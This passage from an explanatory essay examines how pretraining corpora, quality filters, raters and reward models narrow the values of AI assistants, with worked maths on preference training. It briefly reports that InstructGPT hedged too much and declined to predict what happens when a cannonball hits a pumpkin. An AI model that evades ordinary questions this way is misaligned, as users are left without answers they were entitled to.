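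They also object that a utility function ranks every possible pair of outcomes. The nurse in Nairobi may be unable to say whether a better salary outweighs living near her ill father. If the two options were equal to her, another $50 a month in Canada would lead her to choose Canada. It probably wouldn't, so she is not indifferent between them. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both, so a utility function cannot combine them into a single number.

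Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires an assumption about how people make mistakes. If someone rejects a low offer in the Ultimatum Game, an observer who assumes that she wants money will treat the refusal as an error, while another will conclude that she cares about fairness. Her choice is compatible with both readings. If people in different societies depart from the textbook model in different ways, a system with a single theory of human error will misread some of them more than others. A narrow theory could produce narrow behaviour in this way, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not test this.

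They propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. This shifts the problem of representation to the negotiation, since someone must decide who joins it and what happens when it fails. Some of the same researchers have continued the project in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for "thick models of value".

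A recent survey suggests that preferentism remains common. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, asking questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences instead. The researchers had assumed that any paper on the subject would define values, and had to add a question about this after they started reading. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), another review, also found the field's terminology inconsistent and imprecise.

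Smart and colleagues' selection of papers probably exaggerates the role of preferences. They started from four influential papers, searched for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept the papers that treated values as a central subject. All four starting papers concern training models on human preferences or comparisons, so papers that cite them are likely to do the same. Critics of the canon also form a fairly small network. Shazeda Ahmed, who led the Princeton study of the AI safety community, co-wrote the survey, as did Abeba Birhane, whose earlier work on machine-learning papers is among the best-known evidence of the field's narrowness.

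In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), the computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi criticizes more than the treatment of preferences. He objects to the picture of a person as a self-contained reasoner, and contrasts it with ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa in which people become persons through their relations with others. The difference affects practical questions such as consent. An app that asks one user for permission to read her messages meets an individualist standard of consent, even though the people who wrote to her had no say. Philosophers disagree about what ubuntu requires, as they do about rationality, so adopting it would not give engineers a ready-made specification.

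Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, in *Decolonial AI*, argue that the canon leaves out colonial history. They see colonial patterns in the industry's use of poorly paid annotators in poorer countries, and in Cambridge Analytica's use of Nigerian and Kenyan elections to test its political tools. They borrow the phrase "critical technical practice" from Agre. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so this criticism came from inside a leading laboratory. It is less clear that the canon's ideas cause the harms they describe, since a company looking for cheap labour, for example, would outsource annotation whatever its engineers believed about rationality.

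### Counting what the field values

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the field's priorities by studying the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and recorded every quality that a sentence presented as desirable.

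Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization (working well on new data or tasks) in 89, building on past work in 88, quantitative evidence in 85, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need that the work might serve, and four made a rigorous case for one. Only two mentioned that the work might do harm, and one of those discussed it.

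Pairs of annotators double-checked 40% of the papers and agreed on which values were present 87.0% of the time. That figure overstates their reliability because most of the 75 possible values were absent from any given sentence, so two people who marked almost none would still agree on most of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.45 is usually considered moderate. Agreement was better on whether a paper discussed possible harms (0.79), so that finding is more reliable than the exact percentages for individual values.

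Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its leading values in ways that concentrate power. Their clearest example is efficiency. Only 15% of the papers that praised it expressed interest in using few resources, and many presented it as a way to train larger models. Their argument is plausible, but the study examined what researchers wrote and did not measure who gained power as a result. Papers that propose a new method can also be expected to say that it works.

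*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts published from 2013 to 2022. Researchers in computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while those in operating systems and computer architecture stressed performance and efficiency. The preoccupation with performance is therefore common to much of computer science. Over the decade, AI abstracts mentioned seven of the ten values on the list more often. Jiang and colleagues identified values by searching for words associated with them, a method that Birhane and colleagues had tried and found poor at catching subtle cases.

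Both studies are partly out of date. NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work in 2020, after the last of the papers in Birhane's sample had appeared, so "98% ignore harms" describes an earlier norm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) still cites the figures as a sign that AI researchers may be disposed to produce more evidence of benefits than of harms. Birhane's study supports this only weakly, because it sampled the most cited papers at two technical conferences, and researchers who specialize in harms often publish elsewhere, for instance at FAccT.

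### Benchmarks and topics

What researchers test may matter more than what they praise in their introductions. A benchmark combines a dataset with a score, so that researchers can compare methods on the same task. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used, drawing on the public catalogue Papers With Code. They matched 43,140 dataset uses to the institutions that had introduced the datasets. Twelve institutions, mostly Western, accounted for more than half of those uses.

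They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ÷ (2*n*²*x̄*)

Here *xᵢ* is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020, the median for a research task was 0.60, and the team used a statistical model to estimate the increase since 2015 at about 0.11. Across institutions, the coefficient exceeded 0.80.

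Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their methods on datasets made for that purpose. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets had funding only from companies, the American military or the Chinese government. Language research communities relied more on their own datasets, and concentration rose more slowly there, if it rose at all. The direction of the trend depended on how the team set up its model. The finding that critics quote most often is therefore weakest for language research, the branch of the field that produced today's assistants.

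Koch and colleagues acknowledge that concentration also has benefits. A shared benchmark gives a small laboratory a free dataset and a fair comparison with Google. They suggest that the institutions behind popular benchmarks influence the whole field's agenda, but say testing this was beyond the scope of their study.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked at subject matter. They used software to sort AI papers from a large archive of preprints into several hundred topics and measured their variety in several ways. One measure, Rao–Stirling diversity, multiplies the shares of every pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results:

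D = Σ *pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ*

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are the two topics' shares of the research, and *dᵢⱼ* is larger when the topics rarely appear in the same paper. A field scores highly if it spreads its work evenly over unrelated topics.

The study's results are more equivocal than people often suggest when they cite it as proof that AI research is narrowing. On this measure, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread to new applications, and then levelled off from 2017. The study says only that diversity has "perhaps even started to decline". Its data end in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. It also notes that measures based on shares may understate the range of ideas in a growing field. If the number of papers on logic doubles while the number on computer vision increases tenfold, diversity can fall even though there is more research on logic than before.

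Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies concentrated on computer vision, language, advertising and hardware, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics. When the team compared individual organizations, however, the difference between companies and others was statistically significant in only five of eighteen regressions. Some of the narrowest profiles belonged to elite American universities, including MIT and Stanford. Papers with a company author received about twice as many citations on average, which may help spread corporate priorities, though the team did not trace that influence directly.

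### From the canon to the system

The best reason to think that narrow founding ideas produce systems with narrow values is that they supply the measures developers optimize. Birhane and colleagues observe that papers consistently report performance as an average in which every test item counts equally. Suppose a test has 950 questions about life in the United States and 50 about life in Kenya. A change to the model that gains 19 correct answers on the American questions and loses 10 on the Kenyan ones raises the overall score, so developers have a reason to keep it even if none of them favors Americans.

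Early success with a method can also steer the field for years. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) argue that families of models, such as deep learning, organize researchers' work, and that social values help decide which family becomes dominant. They examine the common explanation that deep learning rose because it won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs. Klinger and colleagues add that luck played a role, since researchers had known many of deep learning's central ideas for decades but could not use them at scale until suitable hardware became available, including graphics chips developed for video games.

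But a benchmark on photographs has little to do with filial duty, and expected-utility theory, the most general part of the canon, has nothing to do with it. The theory covers how an agent should pursue its ends, but not which ends it should have. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function can represent any set of preferences that meets a few conditions of consistency. A woman who cares more about her standing among her kin than about her income can meet those conditions as easily as someone with the opposite priorities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the theory for not specifying which preferences are acceptable, but for the same reason it cannot be the source of a model's individualism.

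The theory is still not entirely neutral, because its consistency conditions rule out the nurse's inability to rank her options. Researchers can also add assumptions when they apply it. If they ask raters to compare two answers on their own, they treat values as belonging to individuals, as Mhlambi would point out, although the formula also allows a family or a village to choose together.

The technology has also changed, which makes the inference harder to draw. Dreyfus, Suchman and Adam criticized systems built from hand-written plans, rules and facts. Language models learn from text, and no engineer specifies their assumptions about weddings or ageing parents. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found that the share of AI papers about deep learning had quadrupled since 2012, as deep learning overtook symbolic and statistical methods. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would never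 capture everyday understanding, but wrong that machines would need something like a human body to acquire much of it.

Suchman's criticism holds up better today. An assistant usually receives only what its user types, as the photocopier registered only the buttons people pressed, and it can be just as wrong about what they are trying to do. The idea of the rational agent has also returned in post-training, where developers reward a model for answers that score well. This is the clearest way the founding texts influence a modern assistant's behaviour, but the scores depend on what raters prefer, which those texts don't determine.

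Cyc's engineers chose each fact themselves, so Adam could ask whether their common sense was everybody's. Her question still applies to language models, in a different form. Their developers choose which text to collect, but the facts and opinions in it come from whoever wrote it.

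## Whose writing are the models trained on?

Before a person's writing can enter a training corpus, they have to get online and publish it in a language that software can recognize. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages, then has to find the page, and a filter has to accept it. Each step excludes some people's writing, mostly along lines of language, country and social class, so this section focuses on those three.

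### Getting online and writing in public

According to the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, now use the internet. That leaves 24% offline, well below the 37% that Mihalcea and colleagues cited. Those still offline live disproportionately in low-income countries and rural areas. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries but 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities but 63% in the countryside. The gap between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller.

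Many people who are online never write anything a crawler could collect. A market trader in rural Tanzania may send voice messages all day without creating a public web page. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of who does create public web pages, based on 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creators. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organizations, and the individuals most often worked in the arts, design and media.

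Developers have sometimes narrowed the group further by choosing text that is popular. To train GPT-2, a 2019 model, OpenAI collected web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Gururangan, Card and colleagues note in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) that 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 43% to 19%. In a public reconstruction of the GPT-2 dataset, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

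### Languages on the web

Most public knowledge about training text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives web pages and gives them away. Common Crawl says its data "has always been biased towards English". *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), the source of the page and speaker shares below, compares each language's share of Common Crawl's pages with its share of the world's speakers, including second-language speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, so its representation ratio is about 2.3.

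| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German are more over-represented relative to their number of speakers. This looks more like a bias towards rich countries than towards the West. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) similarly finds that languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are under-represented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

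Hindi is one of these. About 610 million people speak it, or 7.4% of the world's population. In 2023 the news site Rest of World used a count by the web-scanning firm W3Techs to put Hindi's share of web domains at 0.07%. Dividing that by 7.4% gives a ratio of about 0.01. But OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages online, estimates Hindi makes up around 3.5% of web content, for a ratio of about 0.5.

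The two estimates differ by a factor of fifty, largely because they measure different things. W3Techs counts each site under one main language. OBDILCI estimates all web content, including the other versions of multilingual sites, and gives its results a margin of 20%. Their figures for English also differ. English is on 49.5% of websites according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), but makes up about 20% of content according to OBDILCI. Developers can only train on pages that somebody has collected, so crawl counts are probably the better guide to training text. Hindi is under-represented by either estimate.

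Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, gives a rough indication for Swahili, though it shows who gets recorded online, not how much text exists in a language. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that 0.06% of the people in Wikidata are listed as speaking or writing Swahili. If Swahili has about 90 million speakers, or 1.1% of the world's population, the ratio of its Wikidata share to its population share is about 0.05. Some estimates exceed 200 million speakers, which would lower the ratio to about 0.025. The ratio is 1.6 for English and 0.02 for Hindi.

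A language's share of the web is also a poor measure of how much its speakers write there, because many of them write in English. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments on gender, found English in 58% of the sampled comments from India, 67% of those from Kenya and 82% of those from Nigeria. Many comments mixed English with a local language. When Kenyans write in English, they increase its share of the web, but they also contribute Kenyan points of view.

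Text in small languages sometimes comes from state media rather than ordinary people. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) looked for state media articles in FineWeb-2, a large public corpus of text in languages other than English. State media made up only 1.0% of the total in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because there were so many other web pages in those languages. In languages with little text online, state media were a prominent source. A developer who adds more pages in such a language may therefore also add many government opinions.

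### Being found by the crawler

Crawling also introduces distortions. Common Crawl obeys site owners' instructions and tries not to overload their servers, so it under-samples the largest sites. It labels languages with a program that recognizes 160 of the several thousand that people speak. *CommonLID* (2026), Common Crawl's new test covering 109 languages, is part of an effort to improve this labeling. The organization has also asked volunteers for addresses of pages in languages other than English. By September 2025, 67 people had helped it add more than 4,700, according to Thom Vaughan, an engineer there. That is very few compared with the billions of pages in a crawl, though each address can lead the crawler to others.

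English training data represents speakers in some countries more heavily than others. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from one month of Common Crawl. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% led to servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many as the United States and Nigeria 0.03% as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a blogger in Lagos may well use an American server. Lucy and colleagues instead used the places that people mentioned when describing themselves, and India came third, after the United States and Britain.

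### What quality filters remove

Much of what a crawler collects is spam, menus, repeated legal notices or pornography, so developers filter it. Some filters apply simple rules, such as removing very short pages or any page with a word from a banned list. Others are classifiers, which score each page by how closely it resembles text the developer already considers good.

For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell a reference collection (Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit) from random web pages. It used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

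P(high quality) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *wᵢxᵢ*)))

Here *xᵢ* measures how often a word or short phrase appears on the page, *wᵢ* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. Training gives positive weights to phrases common in the reference collection and negative weights to phrases common on random pages. The classifier rates a page "high quality" when its words resemble those in the reference collection, and it cannot check whether the page is true or well argued.

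Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They could compare school newspapers because these are all the same kind of writing and their postcodes link them to census data. In a regression on 968 of the schools, articles from larger schools and from richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values raised the average score by about one percentage point, and moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one raised it by about seven.

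The effects add up, however. Suppose one school is in a rural county where 20% of adults have degrees and the typical home costs $125,000, and another is in a city where 60% have degrees and the typical home costs $500,000. Other things being equal, the regression predicts a difference of about 11 points: 6.9 for location, 2.4 for education and 2 for house prices. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, so plenty of rural schools' papers score well.

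Subject matter made a much larger difference than geography. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered an article's score by five points. The filter gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. Some of the disadvantage for poorer or rural students may come from what they write about, though the school-level regression did not test this.

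A banned-word list can be a harsher filter. C4's creators deleted every page containing any word on a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on 60 million tweets. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Much of the deleted material was harmless. Only 31% of the removed pages in their sample fell into mainly sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science and law.

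The study that reported those often-quoted removal rates also found that African American English made up just 0.07% of C4 after filtering. The share would still have been only about 0.1% if the list had removed none of it, so most of the shortfall arose before this filter or in the measurement itself. A model trained on tweets may classify a formal essay by a Black author as White-aligned English, because it detects only how the essay is written.

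Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters that developers had used, on the websites described earlier. For most of the filters, they checked whose pages would be lost if the lowest-scoring tenth were deleted. A copy of the GPT-3 classifier would have removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors' pages, while pages by news correspondents and game developers scored very well. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average.

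Some of their results were unexpected. They had assumed that organizations, which can afford editors, would do better than individuals, but nearly every filter preferred individuals, even on the same topic. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its national income. This seems to count against the idea that filters simply favour the rich, but it covers only pages in English, and a poor country may lose most of its text long before filtering.

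Programs meant to keep only English text had the clearest geographical effect. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages contained names that led the program to misclassify them, and others gave the same information in two languages. If a shop in Osaka adds a Japanese translation to its English page, the program can remove the English text too.

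### Newer corpora, and the ones nobody can see

These studies describe filters from 2019 to 2023, and developers have since changed their methods, partly in response to such criticism. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that common lists of banned websites wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites. FineWeb2, which covers more than a thousand languages, adapts its filtering to each language. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a corpus in over two thousand languages, replaces fixed cut-offs with a search for pages that look unusual beside the rest. Models trained further on the corpus did better on tests in languages with little text. Such a method could still discard a good page because it is unusual.

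English-only datasets also make up a shrinking share of the ready-made datasets that developers download. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, they have accounted for 79.4% of downloads over the site's history but 67.6% in a 30-day period in late 2025, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. Most of the difference went to multilingual datasets that include English. Hindi and Swahili were not among the ten largest language groups.

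It is much harder to say what the leading commercial models learn from. OpenAI reported that GPT-3's training mix was about 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% pages linked from Reddit, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. Leading developers no longer disclose such specific figures. Anthropic's 2026 system card, for example, lists broad types of source without their proportions. The Allen Institute for AI (for OLMo 3) and the Swiss group behind Apertus still publish their training data or the means to rebuild it. About 40% of Apertus's pretraining text is in languages other than English. These projects show what is possible but are weak evidence of what larger companies do.

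Claims about the text used to train the leading assistants are inferences from public corpora. Common Crawl is probably a large part of that text, but a company can also give some languages extra weight, buy books and archives, or generate new text with another model. Any of these choices could make the training data broader or narrower than the web.

### Knowing a view and adopting it

The "narrow data" account works best for factual knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested several models in five languages on questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States. Even in English, the models were much less accurate on the Nigerian questions. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered their accuracy by 22 to 24 points on the British and American questions, but by only nine on the Nigerian ones, where it was already lower.

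The language problem is shrinking in the best models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of Britain and America when asked in Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third. Nigerian Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the four Nigerian languages (about 1,600), but it caused the least trouble because so much of it resembles English. Models can therefore handle a language better than its page count suggests. But improving a model's Yorùbá won't help it with facts about Nigeria that it never learned.

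Values are a harder case because a mostly English corpus still contains many opinions. Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model built on C4 tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arabs with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in the dataset's New York Times articles and disappeared in those from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, although all of this text was in English. The match between corpus and model is suggestive, but the researchers say they did not show that one caused the other. Showing that would require training a second model on different text.

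If a corpus includes Pentecostal sermons from Lagos and atheist blogs from London, pretraining trains the model to continue both convincingly. It can learn what each writer would say about marriage without adopting either view. The more common view is only a default, and raters and written principles later influence which views the model expresses to users.

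## What do raters and written principles add after pretraining?

Far fewer people shape a model's post-training than wrote the text it learned from.

### Who judges the answers

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on judgements from about 40 contractors found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. They wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes them as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. An automatic count put 96% of the data in English, and the researchers thought the true figure might be 99% or more.

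OpenAI selected contractors partly by how closely they agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. The selected contractors still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

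OpenAI's instructions to labellers probably affected how InstructGPT answered questions. Labellers were told to reward humility about what one knows, and the researchers suspected this made the model hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know.

The prompts came from a narrow group as well. OpenAI took most of them from customers trying out its models, and for much of the project it admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim that they, the labellers or the customers were the right people to set a model's preferences. For an earlier project, OpenAI surveyed 21 of its labellers and found that they were disproportionately White and American (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020).

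Outsiders know less about later raters. Ryan, Held and Yang observed in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) that most human-written preference datasets since InstructGPT include no demographic information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that the pool of raters has become much more diverse because ChatGPT's users, in 193 countries by January 2024, can rate its answers. But many users never rate anything, and those who do may be atypical. The number of countries also doesn't show how much weight OpenAI gives to these ratings.

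### AI raters and written principles

Many raters are now models. Ryan and colleagues studied four openly available chat models, three of which had learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. An AI rater costs less than a team of contractors and can judge far more answers, but its preferences come from earlier text and raters. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Value Drifts* that heavy use of machine-generated preference data could create an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many systems share the same blind spots.

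Developers often train a model on written principles by giving it a list of objectives and having it write answers that follow them. They then train the model to prefer those answers to ones it wrote without the list. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known documents of this kind. Each company writes its own, though developers have sometimes asked the public for suggestions.

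In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for information about who decides how the models should behave. All five developers describe good behaviour mainly as being helpful, harmless and truthful. They often leave unclear who chose these goals, and they rarely explain which should take priority when they conflict. As far as Chalkidis could tell, development teams usually decide on their company's behalf, with little or no published reflection. He objects to calling these goals "human values" because, he argues, most of them are customer service standards. His survey ended in September 2025, before Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, so it may understate what that company now discloses.

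Written principles give a few authors more influence than any single rater has, but they make that influence easier to criticize. Anyone can object to a sentence in a published constitution, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can find out why a contractor preferred one answer to another in 2021. But a principle such as "be respectful" doesn't settle whether an assistant should treat the nurse in Nairobi mainly as a daughter or mainly as an independent adult. When an AI rater applies the principle, its interpretation comes from its training.

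### How raters' backgrounds change their labels

Whom developers hire as raters matters only if careful raters give different answers. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether they do for toxicity labels, which developers use to build systems that detect offensive text. They asked 641 people in the United States about their beliefs and had them rate how offensive and how racist 15 online posts were. The table gives correlations between those beliefs and ratings of the anti-Black posts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

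| Rater's belief or attitude | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Believes that hate speech does harm | 0.53 |
| Is altruistic | 0.44 |
| Is politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Scores highly on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Raters' race made much less difference. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the posts 3.85 for offensiveness and White participants rated them 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they considered the posts. A company that recruited by race alone could therefore end up with much the same labels as before. However, the strongest correlation is partly built into the test, because the scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and people who deny it will naturally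 see less racism in a post.

In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings for each post, as in an ordinary labelling project. The pattern was similar, but the statistical evidence was weaker. Conservative raters were also more likely to find posts in African American English toxic. Sap and colleagues then compared their participants' ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a popular automatic toxicity detector. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored highly on racist beliefs. This suggests that a detector can reproduce one group's judgement without anyone having chosen that group.

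All these participants were American, so the study cannot show how labels differ between countries. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings meant to record differences between populations. One part of the dataset, described in *SimBench* (2025), contains 990 conversations between people and a chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and each question received about 72 responses on average.

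Collecting so many responses reveals disagreement among raters. Suppose 30% of people would call a reply unsafe. A developer who asks one randomly chosen rater has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With 72 randomly chosen raters, the estimate will usually be within about 11 percentage points of the true figure. The developer must still decide what to do about such a reply.

### How a reward model can erase a minority

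Even a perfectly representative group of raters can produce a model that doesn't reflect many of their preferences. Developers often combine all the raters' choices in one reward model, which gives each answer a score. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, applies the formula for Boltzmann rationality to a choice between two answers, with β set to 1. The odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B are then exp(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the answers' scores. If 70% of raters prefer A, the odds in its favour are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, so the gap between the scores is ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

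Developers then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point. In the usual version, training tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ stands for the probabilities that the model gave to different answers before this stage, and π for its new probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. (This β has a different role from the one in the formula for Boltzmann rationality.) Setting the derivative to zero for each answer *y*, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the best possible result:

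π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β)

Suppose the model was equally likely to give A or B before preference training. The new odds of A to B are then exp(0.85 ÷ β), which is the same as (0.7 ÷ 0.3) raised to the power 1 ÷ β:

| β | Odds of A to B | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 4,780 to 1 | 99.98% |

When β is 1, the model's answers split the same way as the raters, but when β is 0.1, the answer that 30% of raters preferred practically disappears. This happens even if no rater is prejudiced, and a larger sample with the same 70:30 split would give the same result.

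The effect of pretraining also depends on β. If the model was originally nine times as likely to give B as A, it will still give B about 79% of the time when β is 1, but when β is 0.1 it will give A more than 500 times as often as B.

These figures describe the best solution to the training problem, which a real training run may not reach. Bhatia and colleagues found that with PPO, which uses this penalty, a larger β kept the model closer to its starting point, as the formula predicts. They report the opposite for DPO, which trains directly on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, so the calculation is not a reliable forecast for every training run.

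*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that helps American students apply to college and learns from its users' preferences. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grants less often, which greatly harms the students who need them.

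For example, suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. Users gain 1.2 units on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but four out of five prefer the answer without the information, so that answer gets the higher reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, assuming unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives, so the rule gives little weight to how much an answer matters to the people who want it. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Raters also have a reason to lie, because someone who wants one answer to win can help it by ranking its strongest rival last.

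Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving strong preferences more weight could hand influence to people with extreme views. They propose instead that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters' judgements conflict. They tested this on ratings collected under two instructions, one to choose helpful answers and the other to choose harmless ones. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in 25% of tests with prompts designed to defeat safeguards. One version of their method, which judged each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13% but was about two points less accurate in judging helpfulness. The method detected the conflict between the two instructions, but the experiment did not test whether it can detect conflicts between cultures.

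### Which stage does the narrowing?

Some developers release copies of a model from before and after post-training, which lets researchers look for the stage at which it becomes narrower. Ryan and colleagues compared nine models this way. In one test, they gave the models transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians, and asked for the secret word. Before post-training, the models were right 5% to 8% of the time, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. In one model, training on example answers raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian English and 15 for Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects reached 17 points.

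The model became more useful to speakers of all three dialects, although Americans gained the most. The small gap at the start is only weak evidence that pretraining had treated the dialects equally, because a model that is wrong more than 90% of the time has little room to do much worse for one group than another.

Post-training also moved the models' opinions slightly towards those of the United States. Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions to measure how closely the models' answers resembled those of people in seven countries. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. They also moved towards Americans' answers relative to those of Jordanians and Chinese people, but did not shift significantly relative to those of Germans and Australians.

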